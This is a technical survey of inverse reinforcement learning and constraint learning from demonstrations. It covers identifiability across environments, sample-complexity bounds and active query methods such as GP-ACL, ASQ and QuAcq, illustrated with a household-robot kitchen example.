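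*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much two environments differ using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. It compares the two environments' spaces of undetectable changes to the reward. The first angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the change that adds the same constant to every reward. The larger the second angle, the better a reward learned from experts in both environments transfers to a third. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards also transfer between very similar environments. Similar environments leave more of the reward undetermined, but the undetermined part has less effect in those environments.

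Some ambiguities about the reward remain however many environments the experts are observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for cases with an exogenous variable, which changes over time regardless of what the agent does. For example, a bonus for windy days gives every policy the same extra reward, so no expert's choices can reveal it. In a simulated grid with wind, adding experts narrowed down the reward until there were four, after which more experts didn't help. Those four were still enough to choose the best behaviour under other wind patterns. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed is related to the number of wind directions.

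Knowing the form of the reward can make it identifiable when adding more experts cannot. Rolland and colleagues also simulated a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Data from two environments did not determine the company's reward, giving a rank of 552 when 799 was needed. Once they specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three features (output, remaining capital and investment), the same two environments determined it exactly.

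These results do not carry over directly to constraints. The theory assumes that experts take every action with some probability, but an expert under an outright ban never takes the banned actions. For soft limits, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that an expert who keeps some randomness behaves like an unconstrained one whose reward includes a penalty, and that the size of the penalty depends on the task and the dynamics. Removing a counter from the kitchen, for example, would leave the rule the same but could change the penalty that keeps the expert within it. The experts in the two kitchens would then no longer share a single effective reward, which the two-environment theorem requires them to do.

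When a constraint is tight, demonstrations also reveal less about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions, the second of which an expert may choose at most three-quarters of the time. The second action earns 2 points more, so the expert chooses it as often as allowed, but would have done the same for any advantage above about 1.1. In an experiment on a 36-cell grid with a known constraint, two learners took the constraint into account when learning the reward and two ignored it. When the constraint was then removed, the better of the two that had accounted for it lost almost nothing, while the two that had ignored it fell short by 0.29 and 0.59. The best cells on the grid gave a reward of 0.5 per step.

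The theory does suggest a way to resolve the kitchen's ambiguity. If the learner had also watched an expert after the counter was removed, that expert's refusal to enter C3 from B3 would have contradicted the faulty cost. But the theory of Kim and colleagues does not cover such evidence, because it requires shared dynamics.

### Safety on average over similar tasks

Kim and colleagues consider identification too demanding a goal, because a robot rarely needs to know the cost of every action in every place. They offer a second guarantee for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution, such as the errands of one household. This guarantee concerns how often a constraint that passes the strict filter will wrongly exclude the expert's behaviour on a new task.

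For a single constraint chosen in advance, this is like estimating the share of red balls in an urn. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the share in a sample of K tasks differs from the true share by ε or more:

chance of such an error ≤ 2 exp(−2Kε²)

The learner chooses its constraint after seeing the data, however, so it might pick one that survived by luck. To cover this possibility, Kim and colleagues add up the chances of error for all the candidates. If there are N candidates and we accept a total chance of failure of δ, the number of tasks must satisfy

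K ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

Here δ is a probability, unrelated to the constraint's tolerance. With 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 530 tasks. After that many tasks, we can be 95 per cent confident that no surviving constraint excludes the expert on more than a tenth of new tasks.

The maze experiment used ten tasks. With that many tasks and 1,000 candidate constraints, the same formula would guarantee only that a surviving constraint excludes the expert on at most 73 per cent of new tasks. The formula does not strictly apply to the maze, because the experiment used a softer regression without a strict filter or a finite list of candidates.

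The figure of 530 is pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any observed share of exclusions. A surviving constraint has an observed share of exactly zero. If a constraint would exclude the expert on more than a fraction ε of tasks, the chance that it survives K of them is at most (1 − ε)^K, the same formula as for the tile in doubt. Adding this up over the candidates gives much smaller numbers:

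| Number of candidates | Tasks by Hoeffding's inequality | Tasks by the direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 530 | 94 |
| 2²⁰, all unsafe sets in the kitchen | 878 | 161 |

Under both methods, the number of tasks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The kitchen has about a thousand times as many candidates as the first row, but needs less than twice as many tasks. Simplifying the description of the constraint therefore helps less than one might expect. The required accuracy matters much more, since halving ε quadruples the number of tasks under Hoeffding's inequality and roughly doubles it under the direct count.

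Excluding the expert mainly reduces the robot's reward, but the learner can also miss hazards. To limit missed hazards, it must also estimate how much more cost its policies incur than the experts do. Kim and colleagues apply the same argument to this difference, which varies over a wider range. If the permitted error per step is ε = 0.1, their inequality gives about 2,120 tasks for 1,000 candidates.

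The paper's final theorem limits the learner's excess cost, averaged over new tasks, to 3ε per step plus a term that shrinks as training continues. One ε comes from estimating the costs, and the other two come from tasks on which the learned constraint excludes the expert. On average, the learner's reward is at most 2ε per step below the expert's. With ε = 0.1, the robot could still incur an excess cost of 0.3 per step, or an average of six broken plates on a 20-step errand if each broken plate has a cost of 1. Reducing this to a tolerable level would require a far smaller ε and an enormous number of tasks.

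These are worst-case bounds, and actual performance may be much better. They are mainly useful for showing what the number of tasks depends on. The size of the floor matters only through its effect on the number of candidates, and the tasks do not have to reveal the cost of every action.

The guarantee is also an average over tasks. An errand that makes up 1 per cent of the distribution could go wrong every time without breaking a limit of 10 per cent. If the household later asks the robot to do a new kind of job, such as catering for a party, the calculation no longer applies, however many weekday errands the robot has seen. A hospital that wanted every delivery to be safe would need a guarantee for each type of delivery, and so enough demonstrations of each type, including the rare ones.

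### Errors after one, two, four and eight demonstrations

Recent measurements show that inference can improve quickly when the candidates are few and well defined. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated two robots carrying an object together, one of which had hidden physical limits, such as a joint that turned more slowly than normal. A third robot watched them and had to work out these limits. The researchers say this is difficult because an action that the robot never takes may be impossible or just unnecessary, which is the same problem as in the kitchen.

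The algorithm predicts how both robots would behave under each candidate limit and compares the predictions with the recordings. It uses both robots' behavior because the healthy one often compensates for its partner. The error is the share of entries the algorithm gets wrong in the description of the limits.

| Setting | Candidates | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod on a flat surface | 2,665 | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
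| Two arms on fixed bases | 172 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Two arms on moving bases | 475 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.009 |

The rod had the most candidates but needed the fewest demonstrations. Two were almost enough, whereas results for the moving arms still improved between four and eight. This is consistent with the bounds, which depend only modestly on the number of candidates. It matters more whether the demonstrations contain movements that the hidden limits affect. For the moving arms, six of the eight demonstrations mainly exercised the arms and only two the bases, so a subset without base movements would reveal little about limits on the base.

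The error for the fixed arms stopped falling after two demonstrations, at 0.019, which is about one wrong entry across all three test cases. Guessing that the robot had no restrictions would also give a small error, 0.074, because most entries in the description are zero: a robot has 18 possible restrictions, and each test case had only one or two. The eight demonstrations covered only six kinds of movement, and perhaps none of them could correct the remaining wrong entry, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

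The error also depended on how much of the behaviour the learner could observe. When Ye and colleagues hid the healthy robot's actions, the error for the fixed arms roughly doubled at every number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations it was 0.043, higher than with a single demonstration when both robots were visible.

These numbers don't show how many demonstrated errands a household robot would need. They concern the limits of a robot's body, which affect its movements in almost every task, while a stack of plates matters only when the robot's errand takes it nearby. The learner was also given the goals, the dynamics and the model by which the robots chose their actions, and the true limits were always among the candidates. Each setting had only three test cases, all simulated.

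### What further tasks leave open

All the calculations so far assume that some tasks will give an expert a reason to enter the pantry. If none ever does, then p = 0 and the chance (1 − p)^K stays at 1 for every K, so we learn no more from a thousand errands than from one about whether the pantry is off limits.

Other features are present in every demonstration. If all the recordings come from the daytime, the learner cannot tell whether the robot may work at night. If every expert carries dishes with the right hand, the learner cannot tell whether using the left is forbidden, less convenient or just not customary. Pooling tasks cannot distinguish a habit that all the experts share from a constraint, because no demonstration departs from the habit.

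The regression of Kim and colleagues makes this easy to see. Suppose that in the first round the learners cross a tile on every trip, while the experts cross it only on a share s of the tasks. With equal numbers of trips, the tile's score is

(1 − s) / (1 + s)

A tile's first score does not depend on the number of tasks. If no expert crosses the tile, the score is 1 whether there are five tasks or five hundred. If a quarter of the experts cross it, the score is 0.6, which is still above the usual cut-off of 0.5. Later rounds may correct the score as the learners change their routes, but adding more tasks of the same mixture does not change the first score. To change it, the learner would need tasks in which the experts have a stronger reason to cross.

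More tasks can even worsen the result when a rule has exceptions, such as the rule that the robot may touch the oven only when baking. If one errand in twenty involves baking, a general ban on touching the oven has a 49 per cent chance of passing the strict filter after 14 errands, 8 per cent after 50 and less than 1 per cent after 100. With enough demonstrations, the learner will almost certainly treat the oven as always safe.

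The softer regression makes the opposite mistake. If the learners touch the oven on every errand and the experts touch it only when baking, the oven's score is about 0.90, so the ban stays in place and the robot cannot bake.

Even if the state records whether the robot is baking, the learner has to learn what is safe in each situation separately. Suppose experts cross a certain tile on one baking errand in five, and one errand in ten involves baking. They then cross it while baking on only one errand in fifty, so clearing it for baking takes 149 errands, compared with 14 if every errand involved baking. Each further condition, such as whether a child is in the room, divides the evidence again. If the state does not record a condition on which the rule depends, the learner cannot tell the two situations apart, however many demonstrations it sees.

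## Choosing which tasks the expert demonstrates

If nobody in a household ever fetches anything from the pantry, the robot can make a task query by asking someone to get a jar from it. A task query can also save a long wait when experts rarely cross a certain tile. If the learner knows which tile to ask about, it can request an errand that ends there and find out at once whether the tile is safe.

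### Finding a hidden penalty by repeated halving

Some of the earliest guarantees for choosing tasks concern rewards. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward for being in state s into two parts:

Y(s) = θ(s) + R(s)

R is the task's own reward, such as a bonus for parking a car, and the learner knows it. θ is unknown, stays the same in every task, and covers things like courtesy to other drivers and respect for the law. A car that parks neatly but boxes in its neighbours does well on R and badly on θ. A large enough R can outweigh θ, so θ is not strictly a constraint, but a strongly negative θ(s) works much like a rule against entering s.

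Adding the same constant to θ in every state does not change behaviour, so Amin and colleagues set θ to zero in one reference state and measure θ in the other states relative to it.

If the learner can choose both the environment and the task reward, it can find θ quickly. In the environment that Amin and colleagues use for their proof, the expert can either stay in its current state forever or move to a reference state and stay there forever. The reference state is worth 0, so in any other state s the expert stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. By choosing R(s), the learner can halve the range of possible values for θ(s) with every task.

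Suppose the true value of tile C3 is −0.6, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1.

| Task | Bonus R on C3 | θ + R | Expert's choice | Remaining range for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | Leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.025 | Stays | −0.625 to −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5625 | −0.0375 | Leaves | −0.625 to −0.5625 |

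The middle of the final range is −0.594. After n tasks, the midpoint is wrong by at most 1/2ⁿ, so 7 tasks are enough for an accuracy of 0.01 and 10 for an accuracy of 0.001. The number of demonstrations needed for an accuracy of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

This formula does not include the number of states because the searches for all states run at the same time. The same 7 tasks would give the values of all 19 kitchen tiles other than the reference tile. But each demonstration has to show what the expert would do from every starting tile. If a recording covered only one starting tile, the kitchen would need 19 × 7 = 133 recordings.

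This search gives the wrong answer if C3 is banned outright. An expert who refuses to stay on C3 no matter the reward leaves in every task, so the range narrows toward −1, the lowest value the learner considered possible. If a later task offered 2 points for crossing C3, the robot would drive over the plates. But if the learner knows that the rule is a ban, it does not need to measure the penalty. Suppose the expert gets a large bonus for the first visit to each tile. They would visit the 19 safe tiles and skip C3, and this single demonstration would cut the version space from about a million candidates to one.

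### When the learner cannot choose freely

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that free choice of tasks is a strong assumption. Nobody can rebuild a kitchen so that every tile has a one-way exit to the same reference tile, or behave as if standing on C3 were worth exactly 0.5625 points. Even the tour of all the tiles takes up someone's time with an errand that serves no other purpose. The proof also works, with small changes, if the learner varies only the environment and leaves the task reward at zero, but that would require even more rebuilding.

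Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can choose the task reward but not the environment. How much it can learn depends on how much the available policies differ in where they spend their time. The learner cannot find the value of a tile that the robot cannot reach, whatever reward it chooses, because every policy spends zero time there. Amin and colleagues measure the differences between policies with a score, and the error in the learned θ is inversely proportional to this score. If the score is above zero, there is a suitable sequence of O(d² log(d/ε)) tasks, where d is the number of unknown values.

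A household robot may not be able to choose its tasks. If the same errand comes up every day, the robot may never identify θ, but it doesn't need to, since it can copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count the robot's mistakes. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and a person accepts it if its average reward per step is within ε of the best possible. Otherwise the robot has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

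Their algorithm encloses all the remaining possibilities for θ in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, and plans as if θ were at its centre. After a mistake, the learner knows that the person's behaviour is better than its own under the true θ, although it was no better under the θ at the centre. The true θ must therefore lie on one particular side of a plane through the centre. The algorithm discards the other half and fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around what is left. Because each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor, the number of mistakes is at most

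2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

The limit on the number of mistakes is O(d² log(d/ε)), or about 3,900 with 19 unknown tiles and ε = 0.1. If three features describe the reward instead, the limit is about 100. It holds for tasks in any order, whereas the bound of Kim and colleagues requires tasks drawn at random from one distribution.

Amin and colleagues prove that every algorithm in this setting makes Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes in the worst case, meaning that the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). In their proof, an opponent asks about one unknown value at a time and sets the task reward so that both options look equally good given what the learner knows. The learner is wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the range of one value. In the kitchen, the learner makes nine or ten mistakes in each pass over the 19 tiles and needs about three passes to reach ε =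 0.1, so it makes roughly 30 mistakes in total. A learner that can choose its tasks freely avoids this dependence on d because it can search all the values at once.

These mistakes are harmless if the person can judge a plan before the robot carries it out. In a more practical version, the robot acts and the person watches for a bad move. The person then demonstrates from the state where the robot went wrong, because a run from the start might never pass through that state. A single run can be unrepresentative, so the algorithm collects a batch of mistakes before it cuts the ellipsoid. This multiplies the bound by about 1/ε².

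### Start and goal points that force a path past the boundary

The learner can make a smaller request by changing only where the expert starts and finishes. The GP-ACL algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* chooses these points to try to get demonstrations that touch the constraint boundary in places where the constraint is still uncertain.

The first step is to find where the existing demonstrations touch the unknown constraint. The expert minimises the sum of the squared distances between successive points, so with nothing in the way, each point would lie halfway between its neighbours. Suppose three successive points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Moving the middle point down to (1, 0) would reduce the cost from 4 to 2. The expert did not do this, so something must block the way just below (1, 1), and its edge there must be horizontal. With a real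 machine, the dynamics or a known limit could also explain the bend. The algorithm uses the KKT conditions to check for such explanations, and marks a point as touching the unknown constraint only if nothing known explains the bend. If the demonstrations are exactly optimal among nearby paths, this check may miss some points of contact but never marks a false one.

The second step turns these points into a map of the hazard. The algorithm represents the constraint as a function that is positive inside the hazard, negative outside and zero on the boundary. Each point of contact gives a place where the function is zero and the direction in which it rises. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to this data, which is a probability distribution over functions. It gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point, with more uncertainty further from the data. The algorithm then draws several functions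 at random from the distribution. Each is a possible map of the hazard, and the maps differ most where there is little data.

Next, the algorithm finds the point on each map's boundary where the Gaussian process is least certain, and picks a start and a goal that should make the expert pass close to it. If the hazard bulges outward there, the algorithm uses a line parallel to the boundary and just behind the point, which cuts through the hazard. It puts the start and the goal on this line, as close as possible to the hazard on either side. The hazard blocks the direct path between them, so the shortest detour should follow the boundary closely. If the boundary curves the other way, this may not work, and the algorithm instead uses a line at right angles to the boundary, with the start and the goal on opposite sides of the hazard. Which case applies isn't known in advance, so the algorithm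 makes both requests. It then adds the new demonstrations to the old ones and repeats the process from the first step.

The same idea applied to C3 gives an errand from C2 to C4, the tiles on either side. But the learner has no guarantee that C2 and C4 are safe, and GP-ACL has the same problem. It looks for points that are safe on the sampled map and have at least an estimated 55 per cent chance of actually being safe. For the starting point of the second kind of request, the threshold is 30 per cent. A person would sometimes have to reply that the requested start is inside the obstacle, and the algorithm has no step for using that reply.

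The researchers compared GP-ACL with a learner that requested random start and goal points. The table shows the share of random test points that each correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated machine and hazard | GP-ACL | Random requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first shape | 0.9996 | 0.9788 |
| Unicycle, second shape | 1.0 | 0.9912 |
| Unicycle, third shape | 0.9956 | 0.9492 |
| Quadcopter, hourglass | 0.9919 | 0.9423 |
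| Point mass in three dimensions | 0.9914 | 0.9724 |
| Point mass in two dimensions, rectangle | 0.9762 | 0.9692 |

All these accuracies are high because most test points are far from any boundary, where both learners do well, so error counts show the difference more clearly. For the first unicycle shape, GP-ACL misclassified one of 2,500 points and the random learner misclassified 53. For the quadcopter, GP-ACL misclassified about 220 of 27,000 points and the random learner about 1,560. GP-ACL's advantage was smaller for the two-dimensional point mass, a simpler machine, ranging from about 0.5 to 3 percentage points across four shapes. The researchers report that GP-ACL was also more accurate for a seven-jointed arm, both in simulation and with a real obstacle, but they give no figures because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

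The demonstrator in the simulations was an optimisation program that knew the true constraint and minimised exactly the cost the learner assumed. A person's path may also bend because of an unsteady hand or a wish to keep clear of a table, and the first step would treat such a bend as contact with the constraint. The results therefore show the value of well-chosen requests when the expert is ideal.

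GP-ACL can also miss a hazard that is far from every demonstration. It only requests paths past boundaries on its sampled maps, so it will investigate an unexplored area only if one of those maps shows a boundary there.

### Choosing the environment by information gain

Changing the environment is sometimes easier than recording another demonstration. A robotics laboratory can quickly change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that chooses environments from a fixed list. The expert has the same unknown reward in every environment.

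The algorithm measures how informative an environment is by how much a small change in the reward would change the expert's behaviour there. If changing the value of the pantry would not alter what the expert does in a kitchen, demonstrations in that kitchen give no information about the pantry's value. The algorithm keeps a running total of the information about each part of the reward and scores an environment by how much it would add relative to that total.

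Suppose the learner has 10 units of information about the stove and 1 unit about the pantry. A demonstration in the first kitchen would add 2 units about the stove, and one in the second would add 1 unit about the pantry. The scores are 2/10 = 0.2 and 1/1 = 1, so the algorithm chooses the second kitchen even though it adds less information. Each demonstration there lowers that kitchen's score, first to 0.5, then to 0.33 and 0.25. After the fourth, both kitchens score 0.2.

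The scores depend on the reward, which is unknown at first. The algorithm therefore goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then uses that estimate to choose the environment with the highest score.

After n rounds, the learner can use the learned reward to plan a policy for any environment on the list. The policy's shortfall from the best possible one is provably at most Õ(1/n). The tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The length of the list affects how long the first phase has to last, but not this rate. For a learner that keeps cycling through the list in order, the guarantee gets worse as the list gets longer, because the learner keeps returning to environments from which it can learn little more. In an environment outside the list, parts of the reward that no listed environment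 reveals may cause further error, which more demonstrations cannot remove.

The researchers tested the algorithm on lists of ten randomly generated environments with 20 states each. When all the environments provided the same information, choosing between them made no difference. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested how well the rewards transferred to 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss of reward, multiplied by 100.

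| How the learner picked environments | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| By information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| In two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| By an earlier method, environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Most of the benefit on the evenly varied list came from using more than one environment. Choosing environments carefully mattered more on the uneven list, where some were very different from the rest.

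The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a test with 100 mazes. The version of the algorithm that chose mazes by information gain from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100, but the guarantee does not cover this version. The two-phase version used a third of its 100 demonstrations on the first phase and caught up only after about 60. The researchers conclude that their theory requires a longer first phase than is needed in practice.

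The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the ordinary tiles it could reach were worth the same. A human expert's behavior in such a maze would probably be less informative.

The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the learner knows each environment's dynamics and how random the expert's choices are. The environments must also be small enough for the learner to calculate optimal policies. If the expert departs slightly from the assumed behaviour, the error grows in proportion to the expert's shortfall. The theory does not cover an expert who always takes the single best action. The experiments used only simulated experts that behaved as the theory assumes.

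### Adapting the choice to constraints

This algorithm learns rewards, and its measure of information would not work for an outright ban. An expert avoids C3 whether the penalty for entering it is 100 or 101. Because such a small change in the penalty has almost no effect on behaviour, the algorithm would score demonstrations as giving no information about C3. To learn a ban, it would have to compare whole candidate constraints and pick a request whose expected response differs between them.

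Soft limits would also require the learner to estimate a separate weight for each environment along with the shared cost, because the penalty behind such a limit can differ between environments. The learner would need a separate guarantee about violations too, because the existing guarantee limits only the loss of reward, and a policy can break a constraint without losing reward.

When the rule is a ban, we can work out the best request in the kitchen by hand. The expert's first detour leaves seven possibilities for which of C2, C3 and C4 are unsafe. Suppose all seven are equally likely, and the expert refuses any errand that would break the rule without explaining why.

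| Errand requested | Responses, with the number of candidates that predict each | Average number of candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| C1 to C2 | Goes: 3; refuses: 4 | 3.6 |
| C1 to C3 | Enters from C2: 1; enters from C4: 1; refuses: 5 | 3.9 |
| C2 to C4 | Takes a detour: 1; refuses: 6 | 5.3 |

The errand from C2 to C4 identifies the unsafe tile immediately if it is only C3, because the expert takes a detour. In the other six cases, the expert refuses without explaining why, and the learner rules out only one candidate. The errand from C1 to C2 is a better first request because it splits the candidates almost evenly. If the expert completes that errand and then the one from C5 to C4, only C3 can be unsafe.

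If the expert refuses only one of these two errands, a third errand to C3 will show whether C3 is unsafe. If the expert refuses both, C2 and C4 are both unsafe, and no errand can show whether C3 is too, because the robot would have to cross C2 or C4 to reach it. The learner would then have to change the environment, for example by asking someone to remove the counter between B3 and C3.

### Asking about features the expert may have neglected

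All these methods assume that experts show everything they care about, but people may forget part of a task or find it too hard to attend to everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup's distance from a nearby laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about that distance or was too busy to control it.

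Merker and colleagues express this ambiguity in a formula for the probability of a trajectory τ:

P(τ) ∝ exp( β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … )

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i, such as distance to the laptop, along the trajectory τ. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about the feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ, so a person who didn't pay attention to a feature gives the same demonstrations as one who didn't care about it.

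Their method, ASQ, relies on the observation that people keep a feature fairly constant if they are trying to control it. It calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Some features naturally vary more than others, so it compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator either pursued or ignored the feature. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, and ASQ picks from the rest the set that the person most probably neglected. The robot names these features, for example by saying that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account.

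When ASQ learns the reward, it assumes that the person neglected the named features in the first demonstrations and focused on them in the new ones. It therefore relies mainly on the new demonstrations for those features and on the first ones for the other features.

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ with a simulated arm and simulated people. Each person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more on request. Averaged over five random seeds, ASQ recovered the reward better than requests about random features did, whichever single feature the person had neglected, and nearly as well as a version that was told which feature it was. There was less room for improvement when the neglected feature was height above the table, because trajectories that did well on the other three features already scored highly. When the person had neglected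 two features, the size of ASQ's advantage depended on which two.

They then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: the robot only asked for demonstrations, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured the change in reward as a fraction of the range of rewards among the test trajectories.

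| Condition | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Request only | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The difference between naming the feature and the other two conditions was statistically significant but small, and it depended on how the learner weighted the demonstrations. ASQ applied its weighting only in the third condition, where the robot had a record of which feature it had asked about. Without the weighting, that condition's result was −0.017, about the same as the others. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant. The question seems to help mainly because the learner can use it to interpret the new demonstrations.

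Naming the feature changed what people did. They mostly said they had emphasised it, whereas after watching the robot's behaviour they often misjudged which feature was the problem. They also controlled the other features less tightly when told which one to emphasise, but the work didn't feel easier. Five people preferred being told the feature, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour, and two preferred the plain request.

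The study did not test the first half of the method with people, because the robot always named the right feature instead of having to detect it. The researchers had also told the participants all four aims of the task in advance. The results therefore do not show whether such a question would reveal a rule that nobody had mentioned.

Variation is a less reliable clue for constraints than for the rewards ASQ learns. Suppose the cup must stay at least 30 centimetres from the laptop. A careful demonstrator might pass at 35, 60 and 90 centimetres, and ASQ could infer from this wide variation that the demonstrator doesn't care about the distance. For a minimum-distance rule, the smallest value would be more informative than the spread, especially if the laptop blocked a shorter path.

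The opposite problem arises when a feature never varies, such as the time of day in recordings made only in daylight. ASQ would treat it as a feature the expert controls carefully and would not query the expert about it. The learner would need a list of features that stayed constant by accident, which the demonstrations cannot provide.

A person can often resolve such doubts with a short answer, without demonstrating anything. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters at all, and request demonstrations only if it does.

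## Asking the expert about particular states

Questions can resolve some uncertainty that no demonstration can. In the 5×5 grid of Chou and colleagues, four demonstrations left three candidate sets of unsafe cells, which differ only in cells X and Y: both are unsafe, only X is, or only Y is. If the learner asks about X and the expert says it is safe, Y must be unsafe, so one question is enough. If the expert says X is unsafe, the learner must also ask about Y. If the three candidates are equally likely, the learner needs 1⅔ questions on average.

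No further task of the same kind could have distinguished the three candidates, because no shortcut depends on X or Y alone. A question about X doesn't involve a path, so the expert can also be asked about states inside a hazard, such as the middle tile of a spill, which the demonstrations could never prove unsafe.

### What each answer rules out

The learner can ask whether a state is safe, whether it may use or change some feature of the surroundings, what the expert would do in a given situation, or which of two trajectories is worse. The table applies each kind of question to the kitchen after the first detour, when 7,168 candidates remain. For the question about a feature, suppose a carpet covers all of aisle A.

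| Question | Answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Is C3 safe? | Yes | 3,072 |
| | No | 4,096 |
| May the robot drive on the carpet? | Yes | 224 |
| | No | 224 or 6,944 |
| You are at C1 and have to reach C4. Which way do you go first? | To B1 | 3,072 |
| | Nowhere, C4 is off limits | 4,096 |
| Which trip is worse, along aisle C or through aisle D? | Aisle D | 6,944 |
| | Aisle C | 7,168 |

A question about a feature can replace many questions about states. For example, one "yes" about the carpet shows that all five of its tiles are safe. A "no" is harder to interpret. If it means that the robot must stay off the whole carpet, 224 candidates remain. But if the expert is thinking of one fragile corner, the answer only rules out the candidates in which the whole carpet is safe, and 6,944 remain.

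To learn from what the expert would do, the learner has to know the expert's goal. An expert who sets off from C1 towards C4 by way of B1 must be allowed to enter C4, so C4 is safe. If the learner did not know the destination, it would learn only that B1 is safe, which it already knew.

Comparisons often reveal less. The trip along aisle C certainly breaks a rule, so if the expert says that the trip through aisle D is worse, aisle D must contain a hazard too. If the expert says that aisle C is worse, aisle D may be safe or just less dangerous, and the learner can't rule out any candidate. A comparison works better when the learner knows that one trip is safe and the other differs from it in a single tile. Stepping from C1 to C2 and back takes as long as stepping to B1 and back, so an expert who objects to the step onto C2 probably knows of a hazard there, although they may prefer aisle B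 for a reason unrelated to safety, such as its window.

### When halving works

A yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of candidates, so telling N candidates apart takes about log₂ N questions. The kitchen has 7,168 candidates, so it needs 13 questions (log₂ 7,168 ≈ 12.8). Asking about each of the 13 doubtful tiles in turn also takes at most 13 questions. Choosing the questions more cleverly saves almost nothing here, because nearly every combination of safe and unsafe tiles is still possible.

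A learner that knows something about the form of the rule can ask far fewer questions. Suppose exactly one tile out of 64 is unsafe. Asking about one tile at a time could take 63 questions, since each "safe" eliminates only one candidate. Asking whether a group of tiles is safe takes six questions, because the learner can halve the group each time. Six questions are also enough to find a speed limit among 64 possible values. If the robot may drive at a given speed, it may also drive more slowly, so each answer covers a range of speeds.

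In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) extend this kind of search to questions with more than two possible answers, such as which action the expert would take. A good question still divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible among its possible answers, and whether such a question exists depends on what the expert can be expected to answer.

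### Interactive constraint acquisition

Outside robotics, researchers in constraint programming face a similar difficulty. A user describes a problem, such as making a timetable, as variables and rules, and a program finds values that satisfy the rules. Many users find it hard to write the rules but can easily recognise a bad timetable. Interactive constraint acquisition learns the rules by showing users examples to accept or reject.

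An example in *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* by Tsouros and Stergiou (2021) has eight variables, each with a value from 1 to 8. We can think of the variables as meetings and the values as time slots. The user knows that meetings 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 3 and 4 must not coincide. The learner is given only the information that any of the 28 pairs might have such a rule, so there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible sets of rules.

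The learner proposes a timetable in which meetings 1, 2 and 3 share a slot and all the others are separate. If the user accepted it, the learner could discard three possible rules. The user rejects it, so at least one of the three pairs must not share a slot. A shortcut that the expert refused to take provides the same kind of evidence. To find out which pair caused the rejection, the learner shows parts of the timetable, such as only meetings 1 and 2. These partial queries narrow down the possible causes, as do the short variations that Chou and colleagues made to their demonstrations.

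The algorithm QuAcq finds one broken rule for each rejected example, and the number of questions this takes grows logarithmically with the number of variables. MultiAcq finds every rule the example breaks, which would be two in this case, but the number of questions per rule grows linearly with the number of variables. Tsouros and Stergiou's MQuAcq also finds every broken rule, but the number of questions per rule grows only logarithmically. In their experiments, it required considerably fewer questions than either of the others and generated them up to ten times faster.

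Speed matters because finding a useful question can take longer than answering it. Each question asks the user to judge an example, which must break at least one rule still in doubt. It must also obey every rule the learner already knows, because otherwise the learner could predict that the user would reject it. QuAcq can take more than 30 minutes to find such an example towards the end of learning the rules of Sudoku.

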